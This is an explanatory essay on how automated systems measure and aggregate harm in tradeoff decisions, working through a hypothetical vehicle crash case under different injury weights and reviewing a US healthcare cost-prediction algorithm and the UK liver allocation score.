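# Choosing measures of harm and combining people's interests in automated tradeoff decisions

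## What an automated tradeoff decision requires

A tradeoff decision is a choice in which every option leaves someone worse off, or at greater risk, than another option would. Drivers, doctors and rescue crews have always faced such choices, and computer programs now make some of them. A program that ranks patients for a donated kidney affects who waits longer, and the software of an automated vehicle (one that steers and brakes without a human driver) affects how much room a cyclist gets. The engineers who write these programs choose the settings in advance, sometimes years in advance, and the same settings then apply to every patient on the list or every cyclist on the road.

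A program that makes tradeoff decisions needs a number that measures harm and a rule for combining the numbers of different people. Changing either one can change what the program does, even if its sensors and predictions stay the same. Philosophers and engineers have worked out the example of automated vehicles in the most detail, so the vocabulary is easiest to explain with that example.

### The five steps

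The decision takes five steps: list the people the options affect, predict what each option would do to them, score the harm, combine the scores, and choose an option.

A person missing from the list of people considered has no influence on the result. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes planning programs that trade the vehicle's own safety against travel efficiency. A vehicle planned this way may drive safely for itself but without regard for the safety of everyone else on the road. The paper's standard for ethical driving is that the calculation includes the costs and benefits for all road users.

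Predictions are uncertain. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, represents this uncertainty with the orthodox model of a risky decision, which starts from a set of possible worlds. For example, a pedestrian steps into the road in one world and stays on the pavement in another. Each act open to the vehicle leads to one outcome in each world. A credence function assigns each world a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that it is the actual one.

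A utility function then attaches a number to each outcome, standing for its moral value. No program can measure moral value, or harm, directly. It works with a proxy for harm: a measurable quantity, such as the probability of death or a predicted injury grade, which takes the place of the harm itself. Multiply the probability of a harmful event by the size of the harm and the product is the risk, in the technical sense of the word. Another name for it is expected harm. (Everyday speech often uses "risk" for the probability alone.)

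The fourth step, aggregation, combines different people's interests into one verdict, most simply by adding them. A person's interest is what they stand to gain or lose from the decision, here mainly avoiding death and injury. Some philosophers prefer to speak of a person's claim, meaning their moral demand that the decision go their way. Its strength depends on what they stand to lose. The choice of term matters because amounts of harm seem to add up naturally, but it is an open question whether ten weak claims add up to a strong one.

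Last comes a decision rule. The best known is expected utility maximisation. For each act, multiply the utility of its outcome in each world by the credence in that world, and add up the products:

cr(w₁)·u(x₁) + cr(w₂)·u(x₂) + … + cr(wₙ)·u(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the outcome of the act in world wᵢ, and the best act is the one with the highest sum. Engineers tend to write the same rule as a cost function, which scores each option so that the lowest score is best.

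The result can depend on whether people's interests are combined before or after averaging over possible worlds. The utility function in Keeling's model gives a single number to a whole outcome with everybody in it, so whoever writes that function combines people's interests before any averaging. One could instead average each person's prospects over the worlds first and then combine them. The order makes no difference with plain addition, but it can with other rules. Suppose an option is certain to kill exactly one of two people, each equally likely to be the victim, and options are judged only by how the worst-off person fares. Judging each world separately counts a death in every world, whereas averaging first counts only a 0.5 chance of death, because that is the risk each person faces.

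### The six-person case

A car carrying one passenger can go straight towards four pedestrians, hit a barrier, or swerve towards a cyclist. Later sections apply each rule to this case, which uses invented numbers.

| Option | Who is at risk | Chance of collision | Chance of death, given a collision | Chance of serious injury, given a collision | Overall chance of death | Overall chance of serious injury |
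|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Go straight | Four pedestrians (figures for each) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| (b) Hit the barrier | One passenger | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| (c) Swerve | One cyclist | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last two columns are products, such as 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 for each pedestrian. Outcomes are exclusive, so a person who dies does not also count as seriously injured, and the remaining probability covers slight injury or none. Each option endangers only the people in its own row. The table does not specify whether the car would hit the pedestrians together or separately. This affects the chance that at least one of them dies, but not the expected number of deaths.

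Of the six, the cyclist could face the highest chance of death and the passenger the highest chance of serious injury. Each pedestrian's chance of death is the lowest in the table, but there are four of them.

### How settings become a rule

Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that an autonomous vehicle will react in some way to an unavoidable accident even if its designer wrote no rule for one. If its programming doesn't cover the case explicitly, its overall control setup determines the reaction implicitly.

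Suppose a planner's cost function contains only the passenger's injuries and the travel time. In the six-person case, the passenger is unhurt if the car goes straight or swerves, but is badly hurt if it hits the barrier. If going straight is quicker than swerving, the planner goes straight. The car therefore drives as though pedestrians had zero weight, even though the designer never ranked them below anybody. A constraint against leaving the lane, which someone might add for innocent reasons, would have the same effect if the barrier and the cyclist are both outside the lane.

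Real designs contain settings of this kind. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a patent that Google owned, describes a program that determines how much side distance to keep from each nearby object, using characteristics such as its size, speed and type. Large trucks and fast cars get more room than slow cars, and motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians also get plenty of room. The stated aim is to mimic human driving. Because lane width is limited, each distance has a weight that sets its influence on the car's path, and the program can treat a distance as a hard constraint, which the car must respect, or a soft one, which it may violate. When the car has a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other, these weights and constraints determine which of them gets the spare half-metre, so they form a tradeoff rule whether or not the inventors intended one.

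A second Google patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), describes a vehicle that explicitly weighs the information it expects to gain from an action, such as pulling out to see past a truck, against the action's risk. Someone must enter a value for that risk before the vehicle can make the comparison.

Someone still has to make this choice when a system learns from experience. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects vehicles to rely on partially observed Markov decision processes, which model a program that acts repeatedly on incomplete information. The program learns which actions to prefer from a reward signal. Nobody writes a crash rule in such a system, but engineers do define the objective, and Roff stresses that someone must specify what "right" is before the system can learn it. In an example from *Ethics-Aware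 Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a driving agent without ethical constraints tried to overtake a cyclist as soon as it calculated no impending collision, and closed to an uncomfortably small side gap. The agent with constraints kept its distance and did not overtake. The researchers chose this scenario, one of four, because it posed a dilemma, so it does not show how common the effect is.

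Companies have reason to avoid stating their rules. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recounts how Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. After an outcry he took it back, and Mercedes's position became that it had not decided. A company can postpone announcing a rule, but it must settle how its cars will behave in a crash before it puts them on the road.

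### Whether crash dilemmas matter

Public discussion of automated tradeoff decisions usually starts from the trolley problem. In Philippa Foot's original case, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In the automotive version, a car must either kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Philosophers disagree about whether people who build vehicles can learn anything from such cases.

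One objection is that these dilemmas are too rare to be worth addressing. Johannes Himmelreich, as Keeling reports him, argues that a car is unlikely to meet such a dilemma unless it is moving so fast that it probably lacks the control to make a meaningful choice. Davnall (2020) goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* and claims that the best available emergency stop resolves every such hypothetical case.

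The other main complaint is that trolley cases treat outcomes as certain. In a 2016 article, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. The transport researcher Noah Goodall made a similar argument that year. Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases set aside legal and moral responsibility, which nobody can ignore after a real crash. Nyholm adds a related point from Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm that the people on the tracks are all equally innocent, whereas in traffic one party's recklessness may have created the danger, and it can seem fitting for that party to bear more of it. Roff objects that a vehicle makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty and never faces the single clean choice of the thought experiment.

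Keeling sorts the opposition into four arguments and answers each.

Keeling answers the argument that trolley cases will not happen by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in a wide range of real gases, even though no real gas is ideal. Trolley cases likewise isolate the properties that make an act permissible or wrong. If harm were the only such property, a surgeon ought to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, which most people firmly reject. In Keeling's road version, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a car could either brake or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and deflecting the skid. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between doing harm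 and allowing it.

The second argument concerns certainty. Keeling answers that trolley cases bear only on the utility function. Uncertainty adds the problem of reasoning across possible worlds, but it doesn't change what the function should measure, and expected utility has no meaning until utility is defined.

Third, critics say that vehicles could not deliberate on the basis of trolley cases, because the answers to those cases take the form of explicit rules, while much of a vehicle's software consists of trained networks. Keeling accepts this objection as decisive against algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs, including Derek Leben's proposal to pick the act with the greatest minimum survival probability. But an account of what makes an action right can still guide the engineers and others who design the car, even if the car does not follow it as a procedure.

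The last argument is that the question is political because people disagree about morality, so society needs a compromise. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since a population might settle on immoral principles.

The reply about gases seems right to me, within its limits. That a case is rare is a poor reason to ignore what we can learn from it.

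The answer about uncertainty is weaker, because a case with certain outcomes cannot show how to value spreading risk across people. In the six-person case, going straight spreads a small chance of death over four people, and swerving puts a larger one on a single person. That contrast would disappear if every outcome were certain, so the case keeps its probabilities. It is still an idealisation, because no vehicle would know them so exactly. Keeling's concession therefore applies here too, since the case can show what a rule implies but would make a poor set of instructions for a car.

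Another response to the critics starts from ordinary driving. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, observes that driving always carries some risk, and that a vehicle may have to expose its passengers to a small risk to protect other road users from an equal or greater one. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, hold that any manoeuvre in regular traffic redistributes risk. If the car between the truck and the cyclist moves slightly towards the cyclist, almost certainly nothing happens on that trip. Over millions of such trips, some collisions will happen, and the chosen position affects who suffers them. The rarity objection does not apply here, and neither does Davnall's emergency stop, since there is no emergency.

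Krügel and Uhl also asked people in Germany where the car should drive. Each participant saw one traffic situation, with a self-driving car between two other road users, and could slide the car left or right. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it and closer to the one with fewer, accepting a higher overall chance of a crash. They did much the same when they imagined themselves as the self-driving car's passenger. Cyclists got slightly more room than car occupants, although with one person on each side the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.088). The answers are hypothetical and come from the 1,807 of 4,104 participants who passed both comprehension questions. Because every collision was fatal, the study didn't measure how people would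 trade a death against a serious injury.

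## How harm is measured: deaths, injury grades, life years and money

A program that makes tradeoff decisions has to treat some number of serious injuries as being as bad as one death, because most people hurt in crashes survive. Crashes in the United States killed 36,500 people in 2019 and injured 4.5 million, according to Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*. Engineers and government agencies use several proxies for harm, which differ mostly in how they count survivors.

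### Deaths and survival chances

The simplest proxy is expected deaths: add up each person's chance of dying. In the six-person case, going straight gives 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 expected deaths, the barrier gives 0.03 and swerving gives 0.10. A program that minimises expected deaths therefore hits the barrier. Death has the practical advantage that it is easy to observe and hard to misclassify, although crash records need a cut-off for people who die weeks later. (US practice puts it at 30 days.)

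A program could use the probability of survival instead. For one person, this is 1 minus the probability of death, so the choice stays the same. For a group, the choice can change if the program uses the probability that everybody survives. If a collision in the six-person case would kill either all four pedestrians or none of them, going straight gives a 0.98 chance that nobody dies, which is higher than the barrier's 0.97. If the collision could kill at most one of them, the chance falls to 0.92 and the barrier is better.

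Neither proxy gives an injury any weight. A program that minimised expected deaths would score bruising a person the same as paralysing them. Including lost quality of life, Blincoe and colleagues put the average cost of a death at $11.3 million and the total harm from US crashes in 2019 at nearly $1.4 trillion. On these figures, deaths account for about $410 billion, or three-tenths of the total. Property damage and congestion account for some $150 billion, and most of the rest is the cost of injuries.

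### Injury grades

The standard injury scale in road safety is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximum). Loftis and Cookman (2022), in *MAIS 3+*, describe it as anatomical, meaning that the grade depends on damage to the body's structure, not on how the body responds. Experts set the grades by consensus, and what later happens to the patient does not affect the grade.

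That helps to keep grading consistent, but it leaves out most of what an injury does to a life, including lasting disability, long-term pain and the effect on a family. The examples in the FAA's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, put a crushed or amputated hand at grade 3 and a ruptured spleen at grade 4. The ruptured spleen ranks higher, even though most people recover from it and the loss of a hand is permanent, because the grades rest primarily on the threat to life, as the FAA explains. Loftis and Cookman call AIS "more than a threat to life scale", so other considerations must also affect the grades.

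The scale is also ordinal. Grade 4 is worse than grade 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so adding grades together doesn't give a meaningful total. A person with several injuries is given the highest of their grades, called the maximum AIS (MAIS), so a second or third injury often doesn't change the score.

Researchers often simplify further and ask only whether a person's MAIS is 3 or higher, an outcome they write as MAIS3+. This turns the scale into a yes-or-no event with a probability, and unlike grades, probabilities can be added across people. But it treats all injuries of grade 3 or higher as equally bad. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that about 80,500 crashes in 2022, among the kinds its investigators sample, caused an injury of grade 3 or higher. The worst injury was grade 3 in 71% of them.

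Grading an injury requires medical records, but a crash record usually starts with a police officer. US officers use the KABCO codes: K for a death, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a suspected minor injury, C for a possible injury and O for property damage only. NHTSA points out that the codes represent the judgement of the officers who investigate the scene. Those officers can't see internal injuries such as a bleeding liver. The Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event* defines code A to include a broken arm, a suspected skull injury and paralysis. An officer can assign code C based only on the person's own claim to be hurt.

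The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended defining a serious injury as MAIS3+. They noted that this definition requires hospital discharge or trauma registry data, which most states could not link to crash records quickly enough. The federal highway agency had proposed using police code A as the definition through 2020.

NHTSA converts police injury codes to MAIS grades with tables called translators, which distribute the people with each code across the grades. FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, multiplies its police counts by these tables in its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026). The tables work for totals over thousands of crashes, but they cannot show which of two people with code A has the spinal injury.

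### Predicting injury before impact

A planning program needs its injury estimate before the collision, and it needs one for every collision that might follow from every path it considers. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out a method that they developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). It starts with how abruptly the crash would change a person's speed. For road user A, colliding with road user B, the speed change is

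Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other. The fraction in front splits that speed between them and gives the lighter party the larger share, which is what conservation of momentum implies for two bodies that move off together after the impact. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5.

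A logistic curve then turns the speed change into a number between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The measure of harm, H, is the estimated probability of MAIS3+. The researchers obtained the coefficients by fitting the S-shaped curve to US crash data, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. With made-up coefficients c₀ = 4 and c₁ = 0.25, and no area term, the pedestrian's H is 0.17 at 36 km/h and 0.68 at 72 km/h, so doubling the speed here quadruples the harm.

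One curve estimates harm to people inside vehicles, and another estimates harm to pedestrians and cyclists, which is higher for the same speed change. Multiplying the harm H by the probability of the collision gives the risk. NHTSA has also fitted logistic injury curves for vehicle occupants with speed change as the only predictor, which gives the general form support from outside Munich.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) uses few inputs in the model because a vehicle cannot know how many people are in another car, where they sit or what safety equipment protects them, and because the calculation has to be fast. He also leaves out age and gender because ethical guidelines and law prohibit discrimination on such grounds.

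In the first fit, an impact on the driver's side wrongly came out as more harmful than the same impact on the other side, because the driver's seat is more likely to be occupied. Geisslinger corrected this by making the impact areas symmetrical. A logistic curve also never reaches zero, a flaw he accepts. With the made-up coefficients above, a collision with no speed change would still score 0.018. He thinks this matters little, because two objects at a standstill don't collide.

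The origin of the injury grades is a bigger worry. Geisslinger writes that the database behind the curve, NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, records severity on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. FMCSA uses the same database, but says that police report the injuries on the KABCO scale, and converts these grades with a translator. If FMCSA's description holds for the data used in Munich, the MAIS3+ outcomes behind the curve are based on officers' roadside judgements, and errors in those judgements carry over into the curve.

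De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, use a cruder measure. They multiply a road user's speed change by a vulnerability factor, which they take mainly from published curves of fatality risk in frontal collisions. They write that such curves would ideally reflect collision angle, vehicle masses and different types of road user, but that such detailed data are hard to find. They assume that a car doesn't slow down when it hits a pedestrian, so the car's own harm is zero. They also ignore the number of people in each vehicle, so a full car scores the same as a car with only a driver.

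Geisslinger and colleagues decline to judge whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life, but their formula counts the two equally. It gives the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, and a death, a lifelong injury and several broken ribs (grade 3 in the FAA's list) each count as one such event. The grade ignores the outcome, so a person can die of an injury graded below 3, but most deaths involve injuries graded 3 or higher.

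Geisslinger defends the measure by assuming that the probability of MAIS3+ correlates with the severity of the crash. This is plausible for collisions of the same kind, because a faster impact raises both the chance of death and the chance of lesser injuries. But the measure can mislead when two people face different mixtures of death and lesser injuries. In the six-person case, a collision gives the cyclist a 0.80 chance of MAIS3+, including a 0.40 chance of death. The passenger has a 0.53 chance of MAIS3+, including only a 0.03 chance of death.

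### Life years

Life-year measures depend on how long an injury lasts, which injury grades leave out. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Suppose an injury lowers a woman's health weight from 1 to 0.8 for the 40 years she has left. She loses 8 QALYs, compared with 40 if she had died. Five such injuries therefore equal one death, which is the kind of comparison the Munich researchers wanted to avoid.

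The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is similar but counts losses, so a higher total is worse. It adds the years lost to early death to the years lived with a disability, weighting the latter by severity. Researchers usually get the weights for both measures by having people compare states of health, for instance by asking how many years of life they would give up to be free of a condition. The main advantage of both measures over AIS is that they include pain and disability, though they leave out the grief of relatives and the work of caring for an injured person.

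Harm measured in life years also depends on the victim's age. If a 20-year-old with 60 years ahead of her permanently loses a fifth of her health, she loses 12 QALYs. A man who dies with 10 healthy years left loses 10, so her injury counts as worse than his death. A vehicle that used QALYs directly would have to estimate the ages of the people around it or assume the same number of remaining years for everyone.

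### Money

When analysts first put a value on saving lives, in the 1960s and 1970s, they used the victim's expected earnings, which would give almost no value to saving a pensioner's life. Governments now mostly use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people will give up for small cuts in their own risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* gives the example of a person willing to pay $1,000 to lower her yearly chance of dying by one in 10,000. Her VSL is $10 million, which is what 10,000 people like her would together pay to prevent one expected death among them.

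Safety is not sold directly, so economists infer its price. To estimate the value of a statistical life, the US Department of Transportation relies on wage studies, which estimate how much more employers must pay for dangerous work after adjusting for other differences between jobs. For its 2013 revision, the department found 15 studies that used a complete census of fatal workplace injuries, and kept nine. Two of the rejected studies had produced values of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, which the department thought implausibly high. The values from the nine it kept ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The department has since raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes. The version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect in March 2026 puts it at $14.2 million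 for a base year of 2025.

Wage studies generally yield a value only for an average injury that causes a lost workday, so the US Department of Transportation values injuries using QALYs instead. It relies on estimates by Rebecca Spicer and Ted Miller of the share of a person's remaining quality-adjusted life that each kind of injury takes away. The average share within each MAIS grade, multiplied by the VSL, is the value of preventing one injury of that grade. The department applies the same average shares and the same VSL to everybody, so these values don't vary with age as raw QALYs do.

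The table combines the department's fractions, which FMCSA still used in 2026, with examples from the FAA. Each dollar value is the fraction multiplied by $14.2 million.

| MAIS grade | Examples | Fraction of a VSL | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | Sprained finger, first-degree burn | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| 2 Moderate | Finger amputation, brief loss of consciousness | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| 3 Serious | Several broken ribs, hand amputation | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
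| 4 Severe | Ruptured spleen, crushed leg | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| 5 Critical | Severed spinal cord, extensive deep burns | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| 6 Unsurvivable | Injuries that end in death | 1 | $14.2 million |

These fractions specify how much an injury of each grade counts relative to a death, which the grades alone do not. About nine and a half grade 3 injuries count as much as one death, as do about 333 minor injuries. But each fraction is an average for its grade, so broken ribs that will heal count the same 0.105 as the loss of a hand.

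US agencies also disagree about how to value multiple injuries to one person. The US Department of Transportation tells analysts to count only each person's worst injury, while the FAA recommends adding up the values of all their injuries when the data allow it. Under the FAA's method, two critical injuries to one survivor are valued at 1.186 times the value of a death.

In applying the VSL, the US Department of Transportation assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk. It warns that this does not hold for much larger risks, when the payment would take up a substantial part of a person's income. Swerving gives the cyclist a 0.10 chance of death, a thousand times the risk in the department's example. If the payment rose in proportion, she would pay $1.42 million to avoid that risk, which is more than most people have. The VSL also reflects what workers accept for themselves,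 so it includes a family's grief only to the extent that the workers considered it.

The dollar figure doesn't affect a choice between harms to people, because multiplying every option by $14.2 million leaves their order unchanged. It matters when a program weighs safety against something else valued in dollars, such as a minute of delay. In the six-person case, only the injury fractions affect the choice.

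Money is a much worse measure of harm when it covers only economic costs. Blincoe and colleagues put the economic cost of a death at $1.6 million, a seventh of their full figure. Medical costs alone are lower for a death than for some injuries, so a program that minimised them would have reason to prefer killing a pedestrian to breaking several of her ribs. A table in *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, a US analysis, lists medical costs of $478,816 for a grade 5 injury, $66,964 for a grade 3 injury and $31,822 for a death.

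### The six-person case under different weights

Let a serious injury count as w deaths. Adding up everyone's expected harm then gives these totals:

- going straight: 0.08 + 0.40w
- hitting the barrier: 0.03 + 0.50w
- swerving: 0.10 + 0.10w

This measure gives the expected number of deaths when w = 0 and the expected number of people who die or suffer serious injury when w = 1. A MAIS3+ measure also gives the latter number. The barrier and the cyclist score the same when 0.03 + 0.50w = 0.10 + 0.10w, so 0.40w = 0.07 and w = 0.175.

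| Weight of a serious injury (w) | Straight | Barrier | Swerve | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deaths only) | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.100 | Barrier |
| 0.105 (grade 3) | 0.122 | 0.083 | 0.111 | Barrier |
| 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.118 | 0.118 | Tie |
| 0.266 (grade 4) | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.127 | Swerve |
| 0.593 (grade 5) | 0.317 | 0.327 | 0.159 | Swerve |
| 1 (same as death) | 0.480 | 0.530 | 0.200 | Swerve |

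Going straight does not have the lowest total at any weight for a "serious injury". The decision between the passenger and the cyclist depends on that weight, and it changes at a value between the official weights for grades 3 and 4. With the same sensors and predictions, a car would hit the barrier if its designers took "serious injury" to mean broken ribs, but would swerve towards the cyclist if they took it to mean a crushed leg.

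Counting life years can change the result even if the weight stays fixed. Suppose the grade 3 weight applies, and the passenger has 50 healthy years left, each pedestrian 40 and the cyclist 15. The expected loss is then 4.9 QALYs for going straight, 4.1 for the barrier and 1.7 for swerving. The car now swerves because the cyclist is old and so has fewer healthy years to lose.

Designers who know only that an injury would be "serious" have to use an average. The FAA does this for accident reports that don't give an AIS grade, taking the simple average of the fractions for grades 2 to 5. That average, 0.253, would send the car towards the cyclist. But it gives rare critical injuries as much influence as common lesser ones. Weighting grades 3 to 5 by how often each was the worst injury in NHTSA's 2022 crash estimates gives about 0.169, which makes hitting the barrier slightly less harmful, at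 0.114 against 0.117. The 0.169 figure is rough because the estimates count crashes rather than people, include some injuries that were fatal, and have wide margins of error. If the true number of grade 3 crashes were one standard error lower, the average would rise to 0.179 and the car would swerve towards the cyclist.

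## What happens when the measure misses the harm: evidence from systems in use

Health systems have used automated scores for years to decide who gets extra care or a donated organ, so researchers can compare what the scores measured with what happened to the patients. In two well-studied cases, the score left out part of the harm and moved help away from a particular group. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, are newer and have driven too few miles for a count of deaths to show much about their safety, so claims that they are safe also rely on proxies.

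### Cost as a measure of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. The places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The researchers had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get.

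The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

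The software does not use race. It uses a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care will cost the following year, and health systems treat that prediction as a measure of need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Spending on Black patients averaged $1,801 less per year than spending on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so other barriers must explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients away from care, and they cite evidence that doctors perceive Black patients differently and that Black patients trust the health system less. A correct forecast of spending therefore ranks Black patients, on average,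 below equally ill White patients. A more accurate model would not have helped, because it would still have predicted spending instead of illness.

To measure the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new predictors on the same data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients whom each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
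|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. All three predictors did reasonably well on all the outcomes, so a developer looking only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

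The paper also estimates that removing the racial gap in health would raise the Black share of the patients the hospital automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target would achieve.

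Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores. That difference could be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They planned to include this change in a later version of the product. The 84% reduction reflects a change in scores and does not measure how many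 more patients got help.

### A five-year horizon for livers

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score has a more suitable target, survival, but counts only the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, began using the score on 20 March 2018, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). The score applies to most adults waiting for a liver from a donor who died by brain death. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to centres.

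When a liver becomes available, the program works through four steps:

1. For each compatible patient, a statistical model predicts survival over five years on the waiting list.
2. Another model predicts the patient's survival over five years with this particular liver.
3. The program subtracts survival on the list from survival with the transplant. The difference is the patient's score.
4. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if it is declined the next patient gets it.

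Write S_T(t) for the chance of being alive t years from now with the transplant, and S_W(t) for the chance without it. The score is then

∫₀⁵ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_W(t) dt

Each integral is the average time the patient would live within the next five years, so neither can exceed five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The transplant would add 32 years to the younger patient's life and 14 to the older patient's. With the cap, both count as living 5 years after the operation. The measured gain is then 2 years for the younger patient and 4 for the older, so the liver goes to the 65-year-old.

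Predictions based on patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh show the same pattern. Median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for patients aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups had equally severe liver disease by standard measures. With a transplant, the medians were 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. The older group's median score was 1,317 days and the younger group's was 706. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before they were ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, whereas many younger patients could score that high only if their disease was in the most urgent range.

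Most groups of patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so the half of the calculation that estimates survival after the operation hardly affects the ranking. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a new liver. Yet the earlier system was replaced mainly to take account of survival after the operation.

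In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that a five-year cap understates how much younger patients gain. The developers had chosen five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer follow-up.

The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer, on average, than patients over 60. The score does not explain all of this gap, because younger patients were already waiting longer before 2018. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, which draws on the BBC's investigation, puts the earlier gap at about 40 days.

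Patients with liver cancer had a different problem. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the program predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. This made a transplant look less beneficial, and in its first three years the scheme rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer on the basis of the score. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, criticised the score.

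The program used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. NHS Blood and Transplant gives the reference patient a bilirubin level of 62 in the model for patients without cancer and 22 in the cancer model. High bilirubin is a sign of a failing liver, so the cancer model seems to have started from people whose livers worked better. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the fault appeared only when someone entered the same patient in both.

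NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. The update dealt with the bias against cancer patients but kept the five-year horizon. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer. The scheme was still running when the ninety-month review appeared in October 2025.

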